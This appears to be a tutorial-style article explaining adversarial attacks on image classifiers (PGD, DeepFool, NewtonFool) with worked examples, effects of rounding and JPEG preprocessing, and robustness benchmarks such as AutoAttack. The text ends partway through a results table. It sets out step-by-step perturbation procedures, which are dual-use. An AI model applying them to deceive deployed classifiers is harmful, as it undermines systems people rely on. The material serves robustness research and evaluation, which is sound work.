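# Projected gradient descent, DeepFool, Saliency Map and Newton-based attacks on image classifiers: how they differ and which survive preprocessing

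## How gradients are used against an image classifier, and what preprocessing changes

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, mislabel it. The difference between the attacked image and the original is called the perturbation, and people often cannot see it. Projected gradient descent (PGD), DeepFool, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA, or Saliency Map) and NewtonFool are four methods for computing perturbations. All four use gradients, which measure how fast the classifier's output changes as each pixel changes. They differ in what they optimise, how they measure the size of a change, and when they stop.

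Those differences matter when something alters the image between the attack and the classifier. Saving an image rounds its pixel values to whole numbers. Websites compress images, and an operator may blur them to try to remove a perturbation. After these changes, the classifier still mislabels some attacked images but labels others correctly again.

Attacks on classifiers predate deep learning, and researchers were evading linear spam filters by 2004. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, Christian Szegedy and colleagues and Battista Biggio and colleagues independently found in 2013 that gradient optimisation produces adversarial examples efficiently. Szegedy's group showed this for deep networks that classify images, and coined the name. They minimised the length of the perturbation, subject to the network giving a chosen wrong label, while Biggio's group pushed the classifier's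 score as far as it would go, to get errors of maximum confidence. NIST still lists building classifiers that resist such attacks without losing accuracy as an open problem, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) starts from the vulnerability of deep networks.

### From pixels to a label, and back

A greyscale image with n pixels is a list x of n numbers between 0 and 1; a colour image has three numbers per pixel. The network turns x into one score per class, z₁, z₂ and so on. These scores are the logits. A last step, the softmax, converts them into probabilities that add up to one:

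pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The label is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit, since the softmax keeps the order. If t is the true class, the margin is

m(x) = zₜ(x) − max of zₖ(x) over all k ≠ t

and the label is wrong when the margin is negative. The images at which it is exactly zero form the decision boundary.

Training a network means computing how a measure of its error responds to each weight, by a procedure called backpropagation, and adjusting the weights. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and carries the same computation one step further back, to the pixels. The result is the gradient with respect to the image, ∇m(x), which holds one number per pixel value: the rate at which the margin rises as that value rises. For a small perturbation δ,

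m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + ∇m(x)·δ

so the attacker lowers the margin by moving each pixel against the sign of its entry. Each gradient costs one forward and one backward pass through the network. Because the computation needs the weights, this is a white-box attack. It is untargeted if any wrong label will do and targeted if the attacker needs one label in particular.

Many attacks follow the gradient of a loss instead of the margin. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, −log pₜ, which training minimizes and the attacker tries to increase. With two classes, the cross-entropy's gradient is −(1 − pₜ)∇m(x), so it lies along the same line as the margin's gradient but shrinks as the classifier grows confident. At a margin of 10, the factor 1 − pₜ is about 0.000045. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Walking on the Edge*, therefore warn that the loss is mostly flat where an untargeted attack has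 to start, and note that attackers commonly rescale the gradient to a fixed length. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, measured a similar effect for a loss aimed at a chosen label, with the gradient averaging about 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. They got better results from differences between logits, which do not flatten out in this way.

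### A classifier with four pixels

An example small enough to work by hand helps to keep the attacks apart. Take four grey pixels in a row, each at 128/255, and a classifier with two classes whose margin is

m(x) = w·x + b, with w = (3, 6, −2, 1)

where b is about −4.0007, which makes the margin 0.015. The softmax turns that into a probability of about 0.504 for the true class. The gradient of a linear margin is w at every image, so a perturbation δ changes the margin by exactly w·δ, with no approximation.

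One grey level, the smallest step in an 8-bit pixel value, is 1/255, or about 0.0039. Lowering the second pixel by one grey level reduces the margin by 6/255, or about 0.0235, and flips the label. No other pixel can flip it in a single step. The margin falls by only 0.0118 when the first pixel is lowered, 0.0078 when the third is raised, and 0.0039 when the fourth is lowered.

The margin is deliberately tiny. A photograph that a network classifies confidently has a score much further from zero, but it also has far more values to change. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) show in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that if a linear score has n weights of average magnitude a, moving every input by ε in the worst direction changes the score by ε·a·n. This change grows with n even though no single input moves by more than ε. In the four-pixel row, moving every pixel by one grey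 level in the worst direction changes the score by 12/255, or 0.047. Inception v3, a network that Carlini and Wagner attacked, takes images of 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, which is 268,203 values. At the same average weight, moving each of those values by one grey level would change a linear score about 67,000 times as much. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply.

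The size of a perturbation depends on how it is measured. Its L0 size is the number of values that change, its L2 size is its Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and its L∞ size is the largest change to any one value. One way to flip the label in the example is to lower only the second pixel by one grey level, which has an L0 size of 1 and L2 and L∞ sizes of one grey level each. Another is to move all four pixels by a third of a grey level, each in the direction that lowers the margin. This lowers the margin by 4/255, to −0.0007, and has an L0 size of 4, an L2 size of two thirds of a grey level and an L∞ size of one third. The one-pixel change is therefore smaller by L0 but larger by L2 and L∞.

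Papers count L0 differently for colour images. Carlini and Wagner count a changed pixel once, however many of its three channels change, while JSMA counts each changed channel. None of the three measures of size tracks what people notice very well. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that limits on these sizes match real threats poorly, but defend them because they are precise enough to test a claim against.

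### Two optimisation problems

An attacker would like a low margin and a small perturbation, and has to trade one for the other. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a comparison of over a hundred attack implementations, divide gradient attacks into two families according to which of the two they hold fixed. A fixed-budget attack sets a limit ε on the size and does as much damage as it can:

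minimise m(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Here ‖δ‖ₚ stands for whichever size the attacker has chosen, and the last condition keeps every value within the range of a picture. In practice an attack may maximise the cross-entropy in place of minimising the margin. A minimum-change attack fixes the outcome and reduces the size:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to m(x + δ) < 0 and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

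Researchers score fixed-budget attacks by the share of images they flip at a given ε, and minimum-change attacks by the mean or median size of the change they need. The two scores would carry the same information if both problems could be solved exactly, because a budget is enough to flip an image if and only if it exceeds the smallest change that flips it. Nobody can solve these problems exactly for a deep network. As Scionis and colleagues point out, the minimum-change problem has no closed-form solution, and the size an attack returns is only an upper bound on the true minimum. A weak attack therefore makes a network look more robust than it is.

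Even with perfect solvers, the two problems produce different images. The solution to the minimum-change problem lies on the decision boundary, or in practice just past it. If its margin were clearly below zero, a slightly smaller perturbation would still leave the label wrong, because the margin varies continuously. A fixed-budget attack continues past the boundary, lowering the margin as far as the budget allows.

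Both problems have exact solutions for the four pixels if the change is measured in L∞. The smallest change that reaches the boundary, where the margin is zero, moves every pixel by 0.015/12, or 0.32 of a grey level. With a budget of one grey level, the best attack moves every pixel by that amount and lowers the margin to −0.032.

### What happens before the classifier

Preprocessing is a function T that takes an image and returns an image, such as rounding, smoothing or JPEG compression. A system with preprocessing computes its logits from T(x) instead of x, so its margin is m(T(x)).

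Quantisation, in the sense that matters for images, rounds each value to the nearest of L evenly spaced levels:

Q(x) = round((L − 1)·x) / (L − 1)

An ordinary image file has 8 bits per channel, so the number of levels L is 256 and the spacing is one grey level. A defender can round pixel values more coarsely by using fewer levels. Engineers also use "quantization" to mean storing a network's weights in fewer bits, which saves memory and computing time but changes the classifier rather than the image.

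Attacks compute pixel values as real numbers, whereas image files store them as bytes. Zhang and colleagues write that most papers tacitly accept a matrix of real values between 0 and 1 as the output of an attack. They object that an attacker who wants to publish a deceptive picture on the web must store its pixels as bytes. Carlini and Wagner solve the real-valued problem, round the result, and repair it if rounding has spoiled the attack. They report that rounding rarely mattered for an earlier attack that changed pixels by a tenth of the full range, about 25 grey levels, but that they could not ignore it for their own, much smaller perturbations.

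In the four-pixel example, moving each pixel by a third of a grey level flips the label, but every value is still closest to 128, so rounding restores the original image exactly and the margin returns to 0.015. Lowering the second pixel from 128 to 127 survives rounding because 127 is a whole level. Some attack code drops the fraction instead of rounding to the nearest level, which turns 127.67, 127.67, 128.33 and 127.67 into 127, 127, 128 and 127. This lowers the margin to −0.024, making the attack stronger but the perturbation larger.

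Smoothing replaces each pixel with a value computed from its neighbourhood. A mean filter takes the average, a Gaussian filter takes an average weighted towards nearby pixels, and a median filter takes the middle value. If a pixel with value 127 sits between two with value 128, a three-pixel mean returns 127.67 and a three-pixel median returns 128. Smoothing therefore acts on differences between neighbours, whereas rounding treats each pixel separately.

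JPEG compression shares features of both. The encoder separates brightness from colour, splits the image into 8 × 8 pixel blocks and rewrites each block as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a number from a table and rounds the result. The divisors are generally larger for finer patterns, so rounding removes much of the fine detail. Decoding reverses the other steps but cannot recover what rounding discarded.

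A usable T must also leave ordinary images correctly labelled, and strong smoothing can fail to do this. The problem doesn't arise with the four-pixel row because its pixels are identical, so taking a mean or median changes nothing, and neither does rounding to 256 levels. Any change T makes to the margin of an attacked version therefore comes only from its effect on the perturbation.

### Two tests that are easy to confuse

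An attack on a system with preprocessing can be evaluated in two ways. In a static evaluation, the attacker computes δ from m without knowing T, and the tester checks whether m(T(x + δ)) is negative. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker includes T and minimises m(T(x + δ)) directly. *AuxBlocks* (2019), which proposes a defence, describes the static adversary as knowing the parameters of the original model but not those of the defence, and the adaptive adversary as knowing both. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) also requires that the attacker construct an adaptive attack only after the defender has completely specified the defence.

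The term "white-box" doesn't always show whether an attack takes the preprocessing filter into account. NIST's definition assumes full knowledge of the system and includes adaptive attacks, yet many papers also use the term for attacks that are computed from the network's weights without the filter. If "white-box" means only access to the weights, knowledge of the filter has to be specified separately.

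An adaptive test is more informative about a defence than a static one. An adaptive attacker can always submit the static attacker's image, so the best adaptive result within a given budget is at least as damaging as the static one. A successful static attack shows that the system is vulnerable, but a failed one shows only that one set of images, made for a different target, did not carry over. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner had considered such an attacker in a 2017 paper, but only to show that some defences failed even against a weak attacker. They now regret not making that explicit and discourage others from citing the paper in support of static tests. Adaptive testing is also hard to do well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen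 published defences whose evaluations had attempted adaptive attacks.

The static evaluation deserves that verdict as a test of security, but it can still be informative about the attacks, because a fixed filter's effect on a finished image depends on how the attack made the image. In *An Adaptive View of Adversarial Robustness from Test-time Smoothing Defense*, Tang, Fan and Yezzi (2019) ran PGD, DeepFool, Saliency Map and NewtonFool against the same network, ResNet-152, on ImageNet photographs. They described PGD as a strong attack that simple quantisation cannot undo. For attacks that needed floating-point accuracy, they stored the images in a format that preserves it.

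Carlini and Wagner changed Inception v3's labels by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. This changes a pixel by at most one grey level, and 8-bit rounding leaves the change intact because it is already in whole steps. PGD may therefore survive not because its perturbations are larger, but because of how far beyond the decision boundary it stops or how it distributes the change over the pixels.

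## Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an attack that raises the classifier's loss as far as a fixed limit on perturbation size allows. It is called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative. The limit is usually an L∞ size ε, so no pixel value may change by more than ε. PGD grew out of two simpler attacks: the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step, and the basic iterative method, which takes several.

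### One step

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in 2014. If ℓ(x) is the cross-entropy −log pₜ(x) for the true class t, FGSM computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ℓ(x))

The sign function turns each non-zero entry of the gradient into +1 or −1 and leaves zeros unchanged. Every pixel value with a non-zero entry therefore moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, however small the entry is.

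On a linear model with an L∞ limit, keeping only the signs of the gradient gives the step that lowers the margin most. If the margin is w·x + b, a perturbation δ changes it by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ. An L∞ limit of ε applies to each δᵢ separately, so the attacker can minimise each term by itself. Term i reaches its lowest value, −ε|wᵢ|, at δᵢ = −ε·sign(wᵢ). The optimal step still moves a pixel with a tiny weight by the full ε, because change left unused there cannot be transferred to another pixel. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy points exactly opposite to the margin's, so the FGSM step is this optimal step. Changes of the same size with random signs would have almost no effect on average, because their contributions to the sum cancel.

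For the four-pixel classifier with weights (3, 6, −2, 1) and a limit of ε = 2/255, the change that lowers the margin most is (−2, −2, +2, −2) grey levels. The absolute weights add up to 12, so the margin falls by 24/255, or 0.094, from 0.015 to −0.079.

In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, but a single long step uses only the gradient at the starting point. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) tested this on Inception v3 with all 50,000 validation images from ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. FGSM halved the network's accuracy when each pixel could change by at most 2 grey levels, but raising the limit to 32 barely lowered accuracy further. Repeated small steps caused more errors than FGSM, with finer perturbations.

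### Many steps

The version with small steps is the basic iterative method, which Kurakin and colleagues proposed in the same paper. It starts from the original image, x₀ = x, and repeats

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ℓ(xₖ)))

where α is the step size. The clipping returns any value that has left the range from x − ε to x + ε to the nearer end of that range, and does the same for the range of valid pixels, 0 to 1. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by one grey level per step. They took the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, with ε in grey levels, so that the image could reach the edge of its allowed box. For a limit of 16 grey levels that means 20 steps.

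With one-level steps and a limit of two, the first step changes the four-pixel row by (−1, −1, +1, −1), which already makes the margin −0.032. The second step brings the total change to (−2, −2, +2, −2) and the margin to −0.079. A third step would move each pixel three levels from its original value, and clipping would reduce that to two.

Aleksander Madry and colleagues refined the method in 2017 under the name PGD. Their version starts from a random point in the box, whereas the basic iterative method starts from the image itself, as Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, point out, adding that people often treat the two as identical. The full procedure is:

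1. Add to each pixel value a random amount between −ε and ε, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project the image onto the box, meaning replace it with the nearest image that obeys the limit. The box limits each value separately, so this is the same clipping as before.
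5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Restart from another random point if the budget of computing time allows, and keep the most damaging result.

For a targeted attack, the attacker lowers the cross-entropy of the chosen class and leaves the rest unchanged.

PGD uses a random start and restarts because a deep network's loss can have several peaks within the box, and the starting point determines which one the steps climb. A random start can put a pixel at +ε when it should end at −ε, so the step size times the number of steps should be at least 2ε. Restarts can require a lot of computation. In one defence paper from 2019, a variant of PGD used 180 restarts of 200 steps, which is 36,000 gradients for a single image.

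The L2 version changes two of these operations. Zhang and colleagues write its step with the gradient scaled to length one in place of its sign:

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + α · g / ‖g‖₂), with g = ∇ℓ(xₖ)

The projection P now limits the Euclidean length of the total perturbation xₖ₊₁ − x to ε. If the perturbation is longer, P scales it down to length ε and then clips the image to valid pixel values. Under this limit, changing one pixel less allows a larger change to another, so the best change for a linear model is proportional to the weights.

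The perturbation (−2, −2, +2, −2) has an L2 size of 4 grey levels. A perturbation of the same size but proportional to the weights, about (−1.70, −3.39, +1.13, −0.57), lowers the margin to −0.096 instead of −0.079. The second pixel now changes by more than the L∞ limit allows, the fourth changes by only about half a level, and none of the changes is a whole number.

### Where the finished image lies

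PGD's objective has no penalty for the size of the perturbation, so nothing draws a pixel back towards its original value. As long as the sign of its gradient stays the same, a pixel moves by α at every step until its perturbation reaches the limit of ±ε, and the projection holds it there. On a linear model, every pixel with a non-zero weight ends exactly at the limit, unless it reaches black or white first. On a deep network, the signs can change between steps, and a pixel whose sign alternates hovers around one value, possibly far from the limit. Many pixels usually end at or near the limit, but the share depends on the network, the step size and the number of steps.

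Like any fixed-budget attack, PGD also continues past the decision boundary. In the four-pixel example, the boundary is 0.32 of a grey level away in L∞, and PGD with a limit of two levels goes six times as far. The image would still be misclassified if the perturbation were shrunk to a sixth of its size.

An attacker who stops at the first wrong label loses both properties. With steps of a tenth of a grey level, the example's label flips at the fourth step, when each pixel has moved by 0.4 and the margin is −0.004. Rounding to whole levels would undo that change but leave the perturbation (−2, −2, +2, −2) intact. Shrinking the result afterwards has a similar effect. To compare PGD with minimum-change attacks, Zhang and colleagues ran it with several values of ε and used the smallest successful perturbation for each image. This is a reasonable way to compare sizes, but it selects different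 images from those a fixed ε would produce.

Even so, a large gap remained between the two families. On ImageNet photographs and Inception v3, with 20 gradients per image, the L∞ iterative attack needed a mean L2 size of 4.90, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. That is equivalent to changing every value in the image by about 2.4 grey levels. Boundary projection, the attack that Zhang and colleagues propose, needed 0.35, equivalent to changing 3 per cent of the values by one grey level. It stops its first stage at the first wrong label, after 3 of the 20 gradients on average, and uses the rest to shrink the perturbation. The comparison slightly disadvantages the L∞ attack, because that attack limits L∞ size and the test measured L2.

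Morimoto and colleagues show why minimised perturbations are fragile. If a perturbation moves an image just past the decision boundary, moving the image slightly back towards the original restores the label. They use this to repair adversarial examples by attacking them a second time until the label changes again. They also say that white-box attacks in general produce images close to the boundary, but their derivation assumes a minimised perturbation, which PGD does not produce when it uses its whole budget.

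*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) provides some experimental support for this fragility. Croce and Hein mostly left FAB, a minimum-change attack, out of their tests on classifiers with random components, because its images lie so close to the boundary that a small variation in the classifier can undo them. They did test it on three versions of the JEM classifier, where accuracy stayed at 63 to 66 per cent, against 7 to 12 per cent under an improved form of PGD. Closeness to the boundary may not fully explain this, since FAB did just as badly on the version in which randomness played little part.

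### Where PGD fails

PGD users must choose the step size, the number of steps, the loss and the number of restarts. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) warns that poor choices can still substantially overestimate robustness.

The step size can be too small or too large. Ten steps of ε/100 cover only a tenth of the allowed distance. A step of 2ε takes every pixel with a non-zero gradient to the edge of its range, so the attack jumps between corners of the box and never tries points inside it. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes between these extremes. The loss levelled off after a few steps except at very small step sizes, which did not give better results in the end. They conclude that the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

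The second fault is that the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks as the classifier grows confident. Taking the sign removes the gradient's scale, so the shrinking does no harm until the computer rounds entries to exactly zero. The sign of those entries is then zero too, and the corresponding pixels don't change. For example, multiplying the logits of the four-pixel classifier by 10,000 leaves every label and the boundary unchanged but raises the margin to 150. The wrong class then has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁵, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero, so the basic iterative method returns the original image unchanged.

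Real defences have had this effect. Croce and Hein attacked a network that had been trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using a method that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. The gradient of the cross-entropy was zero at almost every pixel value, so PGD had hardly any effect. Dividing the logits by a constant, which cannot change any predicted label, made the attack much more effective. Using the margin as the loss avoids this flattening, but the margin still scales with the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle cause problems for it too.

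Flat loss is one case of a wider problem called gradient masking, in which the gradients are zero or point in useless directions even though adversarial examples exist within the budget. A rounding step in front of the classifier also masks gradients, so an attacker has to find a substitute for them. Masking is often revealed when an attack that doesn't use gradients does better than attacks that do. Against a defence that Xiao and colleagues published in 2020, PGD with an improved step rule reduced accuracy to 40 per cent using the cross-entropy loss and 32 per cent using a better loss. Square Attack, a random search that sees only the classifier's scores, reduced it to 20 per cent. Xiao and colleagues had reported 52.4 per cent.

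### Auto-PGD and AutoAttack

Croce and Hein answer the first fault with Auto-PGD, which chooses the step size as it runs and leaves the user only the number of steps to set. It begins with steps of 2ε, to explore the box, and reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps these fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At a checkpoint it halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

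- fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the last checkpoint left the step size unchanged, and the highest loss so far has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, the algorithm resumes the search from the image with the highest loss so far. Each move combines three quarters of the new step with a momentum term, which is a quarter of the previous move. The algorithm returns the image with the highest loss rather than the first misclassified one, so, like PGD, it tends to go well past the decision boundary.

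For the second fault they designed a new loss, the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(zₜ − max of zₖ over k ≠ t) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the margin. For logits of 10, 8 and 2, with the first class true, the loss is −2/8, or −0.25, and it remains −0.25 if someone multiplies all three by 10,000. The loss therefore responds to the order and relative spacing of the logits, but not to their scale.

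Croce and Hein compared the two remedies on 43 networks trained to resist L∞ attacks. With the cross-entropy loss, the best fixed-step setting of PGD left a mean accuracy of 54.84 per cent, and Auto-PGD left 54.00. With the new loss, the figures were 50.47 and 48.53. Changing the loss lowered accuracy by four to five points, and changing the step rule lowered it by one or two. With the margin as the loss, Auto-PGD left a mean accuracy of 49.46 per cent, almost as low as with the new loss, but the margin loss did far worse on some networks.

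Neither remedy helps much if the gradients themselves are useless, and so AutoAttack combines four attacks:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy;
- Auto-PGD on a targeted form of the new loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores;
- a targeted form of FAB, aimed at the same nine classes;
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries to the classifier.

The user doesn't need to tune anything. The three gradient attacks take 100 steps per run, and an image counts as broken if any of the four attacks changes its label.

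On 49 deterministic networks from published defence papers, AutoAttack found a lower accuracy than the papers had reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8. The exception was a defence tested with 180 restarts, where AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the reported accuracy with much less computation. The four component attacks failed on different networks. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss left one defence with 89.48 per cent accuracy, while the targeted version broke it completely. The targeted version was the most dependable, never more than 12 points behind the best of the four.

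On a network with usable gradients, the extra attacks add little. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, a 2026 paper on fast training methods, found that the full suite broke no images beyond those its two Auto-PGD attacks had already broken.

### How much accuracy remains

The main defence against PGD is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network throughout training and teach it to label the attacked images correctly. RobustBench maintains a public leaderboard of such networks and uses AutoAttack as the standard test. It also invites attacks adapted to a particular defence, especially where AutoAttack's results suggest that the test overstates that defence's robustness. RobustBench excludes classifiers whose gradients with respect to the image are zero. This rules out networks that round their input, so the leaderboard does not measure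 this kind of preprocessing.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected all 186 entries on four of the leaderboards. The newest entry dated from 2024. MeanSparse, a technique that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features, held first place on all four leaderboards.

| Images and limit | Entries | Mean accuracy under AutoAttack | Best entry under AutoAttack | Same entry, no attack |
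|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 53.44% | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 76.36% | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 32.12% | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 46.69% | 62.12% | 78.80% |

The same kinds of network score higher under plain PGD than under AutoAttack. *MeanSparse* (2024) reports 78.21 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50 steps of PGD, three points above the leaderboard's figure, and 50.64 per cent on CIFAR-100, about six points above. A network in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) had a wider gap, scoring 51.31 per cent under PGD and 42.43 under AutoAttack. In the same paper, networks trained only on FGSM images kept 61.58 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack when the limit was 4/255 in both training and testing. When it was 8/255, they kept none, although they still labelled 84.89 per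 cent of unattacked images correctly.

The choice between PGD and AutoAttack can change which network looks more robust. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports accuracy under both attacks for a range of ImageNet classifiers. For eleven of them, accuracy was between 2.3 and 6.0 percentage points higher under 100 steps of PGD than under AutoAttack. One of the eleven scored higher than another under PGD (48.4 per cent to 46.0) but lower under AutoAttack (42.4 to 43.1). Researchers still publish PGD scores, usually next to AutoAttack scores. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, reports both, with PGD runs of 20 and 100 steps.

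PGD's faults matter much less on networks without adversarial training, which have almost no resistance to attack. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), AutoAttack reduced nearly all such networks to below 10 per cent accuracy. The paper relies mainly on a simpler test because that success rate was too high for its purposes. In the ImageNet tests by Zhang and colleagues, the L∞ iterative attack changed the label of essentially every image within 20 steps, without any of Auto-PGD's refinements.

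## DeepFool and NewtonFool, two attacks built on Newton's method

PGD moves an image by a fixed amount at each step, for a set number of steps. DeepFool and NewtonFool have no perturbation limit. At each step, they estimate how far the image still has to move and move it accordingly, so the attack determines the size of the perturbation. Both get this estimate from Newton's method, a procedure for solving equations. DeepFool uses it to find where the margin is zero, and NewtonFool uses it to lower the probability of the label the classifier currently gives.

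### One equation in many unknowns

In its simplest form, Newton's method finds a number x at which a function f equals a chosen value v. It replaces f with its tangent line at the current guess, and the point where that line equals v becomes the next guess. For example, to solve x² = 2, we can start at 1.5, where the function is 0.25 too high and has a slope of 3. The next guess is 1.5 − 0.25/3, or about 1.41667. The one after is about 1.414216, which is within about 0.000002 of the square root of 2. Close to a solution, the number of correct digits roughly doubles at each step, which is called quadratic convergence.

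An image classifier gives a single equation with as many unknowns as the image has values. If g is the gradient of f at the image x, the linearised equation for a perturbation r is

f(x) + g·r = v

and infinitely many perturbations satisfy it. Newton's method takes the shortest. To find it, split r into a part along g and a part at right angles to g. The part at right angles leaves g·r unchanged and only adds length, so the shortest solution has none of it. That leaves r = a·g for some number a, and substituting this into the equation gives

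r = (v − f(x)) · g / ‖g‖²

The step has length |v − f(x)| / ‖g‖, so it is shorter where f is steeper. The method then computes a new gradient at x + r and repeats.

Another procedure, also called Newton's method, minimises a function using second derivatives. DeepFool and NewtonFool, like PGD, need only gradients.

### DeepFool with two classes

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, take the margin as the function and zero as the value it should reach. For a linear classifier with margin m(x) = w·x + b, the step is

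r = −m(x) · w / ‖w‖²

which runs straight from the image to the nearest point of the decision boundary. It is the exact solution of the minimum-change problem in L2, provided no pixel leaves its valid range. A deep network's gradient changes along the way, so DeepFool recomputes it after each step and continues until the label changes. The perturbation it returns is the sum of all the steps.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that with two classes, DeepFool is Newton's method for a system with fewer equations than unknowns, and that it can also be seen as gradient descent with an adaptive step size. The steps often converge to a point on the decision boundary, where the label has not yet changed, so DeepFool multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02 to push the image across.

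For the four-pixel classifier, ‖w‖² is 9 + 36 + 4 + 1 = 50 and the margin is 0.015, so the step is −0.0003w, or (−0.23, −0.46, +0.15, −0.08) in grey levels. This step brings the margin to zero, and the overshoot then lowers the margin to −0.0003. The total change has an L2 size of 0.55 grey levels. PGD with a limit of two grey levels changed the same row by 4 grey levels in L2 and left a margin of −0.079.

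The overshoot is a fraction of the perturbation, so an image that starts further from the boundary also ends further beyond it. If b were larger and the starting margin were 1, the step would be −0.02w, the second pixel would change by about 31 grey levels, and the final margin would be −0.02.

### Choosing among many classes

With more than two classes, DeepFool also has to decide which wrong label to head for. It starts from the label that the network gives the original image. If the network is right, that is the true class t. For every other class k, the attack computes two quantities at the current image:

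fₖ = zₖ − zₜ and wₖ = ∇zₖ − ∇zₜ

The score difference fₖ gives how far class k trails class t, and the gradient difference wₖ gives the direction in which k catches up fastest. The estimated distance to the boundary between k and t is |fₖ| / ‖wₖ‖. DeepFool picks the class with the smallest distance, which may not be the class with the second-highest score. Suppose class A trails by 1 with a gradient difference of length 2, and class B trails by 2 with a gradient difference of length 8. The boundary with A is 0.5 away and the boundary with B is 0.25 away, so DeepFool moves the image toward the boundary with B.

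The whole attack is a short loop:

1. Compute the logits and their gradients at the current image.
2. Find the class l with the smallest estimated distance.
3. Add the step |fₗ| · wₗ / ‖wₗ‖² to the image.
4. Return to the first step if the label is still t.
5. Otherwise, multiply the total perturbation by 1.02.

In a linear classifier, the images labelled t fill a region with flat sides, and the rule finds the nearest side in one step. In a deep network the sides are curved, so DeepFool approximates them with flat ones, moves to the nearest of these, and makes a new approximation there. The class it moves toward can therefore change between steps.

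DeepFool's loop needs a gradient for every class, or 1,000 per step on ImageNet. Foolbox, an open-source library of attacks, by default considers only the ten most likely classes and stops after at most 50 steps. The original formulation doesn't keep pixel values within the valid range. In *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, the paper on another open-source library (ART), Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018) describe a version that clips the image to that range after each step and again after the overshoot.

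### Other measures of size

The L∞ version of DeepFool changes only the formulas for the distance and the step. Moving every value by s changes a linear score by at most s‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Closing a gap of |fₗ| therefore takes an s of |fₗ| / ‖wₗ‖₁, and the step is

r = (|fₗ| / ‖wₗ‖₁) · sign(wₗ)

This step has the same form as a step of the fast gradient sign method, but the attack computes the step's length instead of having the user set it. This version of DeepFool also uses ‖wₖ‖₁ to compare distances, so it may choose a different class than the L2 version does.

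Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give a general formula for any Lp size, of which L2 and L∞ are two cases:

r = |fₗ| · |wₗ|^(q−1) · sign(wₗ) / (‖wₗ‖_q)^q, with q = p / (p − 1)

As p falls towards 1, q grows without limit and the step concentrates on the pixel with the largest weight. This changes a linear score by a given amount with the smallest L1 size, the sum of the absolute changes. On the four-pixel row, the different measures give quite different perturbations, shown here in grey levels before the overshoot.

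| Size minimised | Change to the four pixels | L2 size | L∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | −0.23, −0.46, +0.15, −0.08 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| L∞ | −0.32, −0.32, +0.32, −0.32 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| L1 | 0, −0.64, 0, 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

### How small the perturbations are

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the L2 version of DeepFool on six networks, two each for MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They divided the L2 norm of each perturbation by the L2 norm of the original image, and averaged this ratio over the images. They compared DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method and the optimisation that Szegedy's group used in 2013, and timed each attack per image.

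| Network | DeepFool | Gradient sign | Szegedy's group |
|---|---|---|---|
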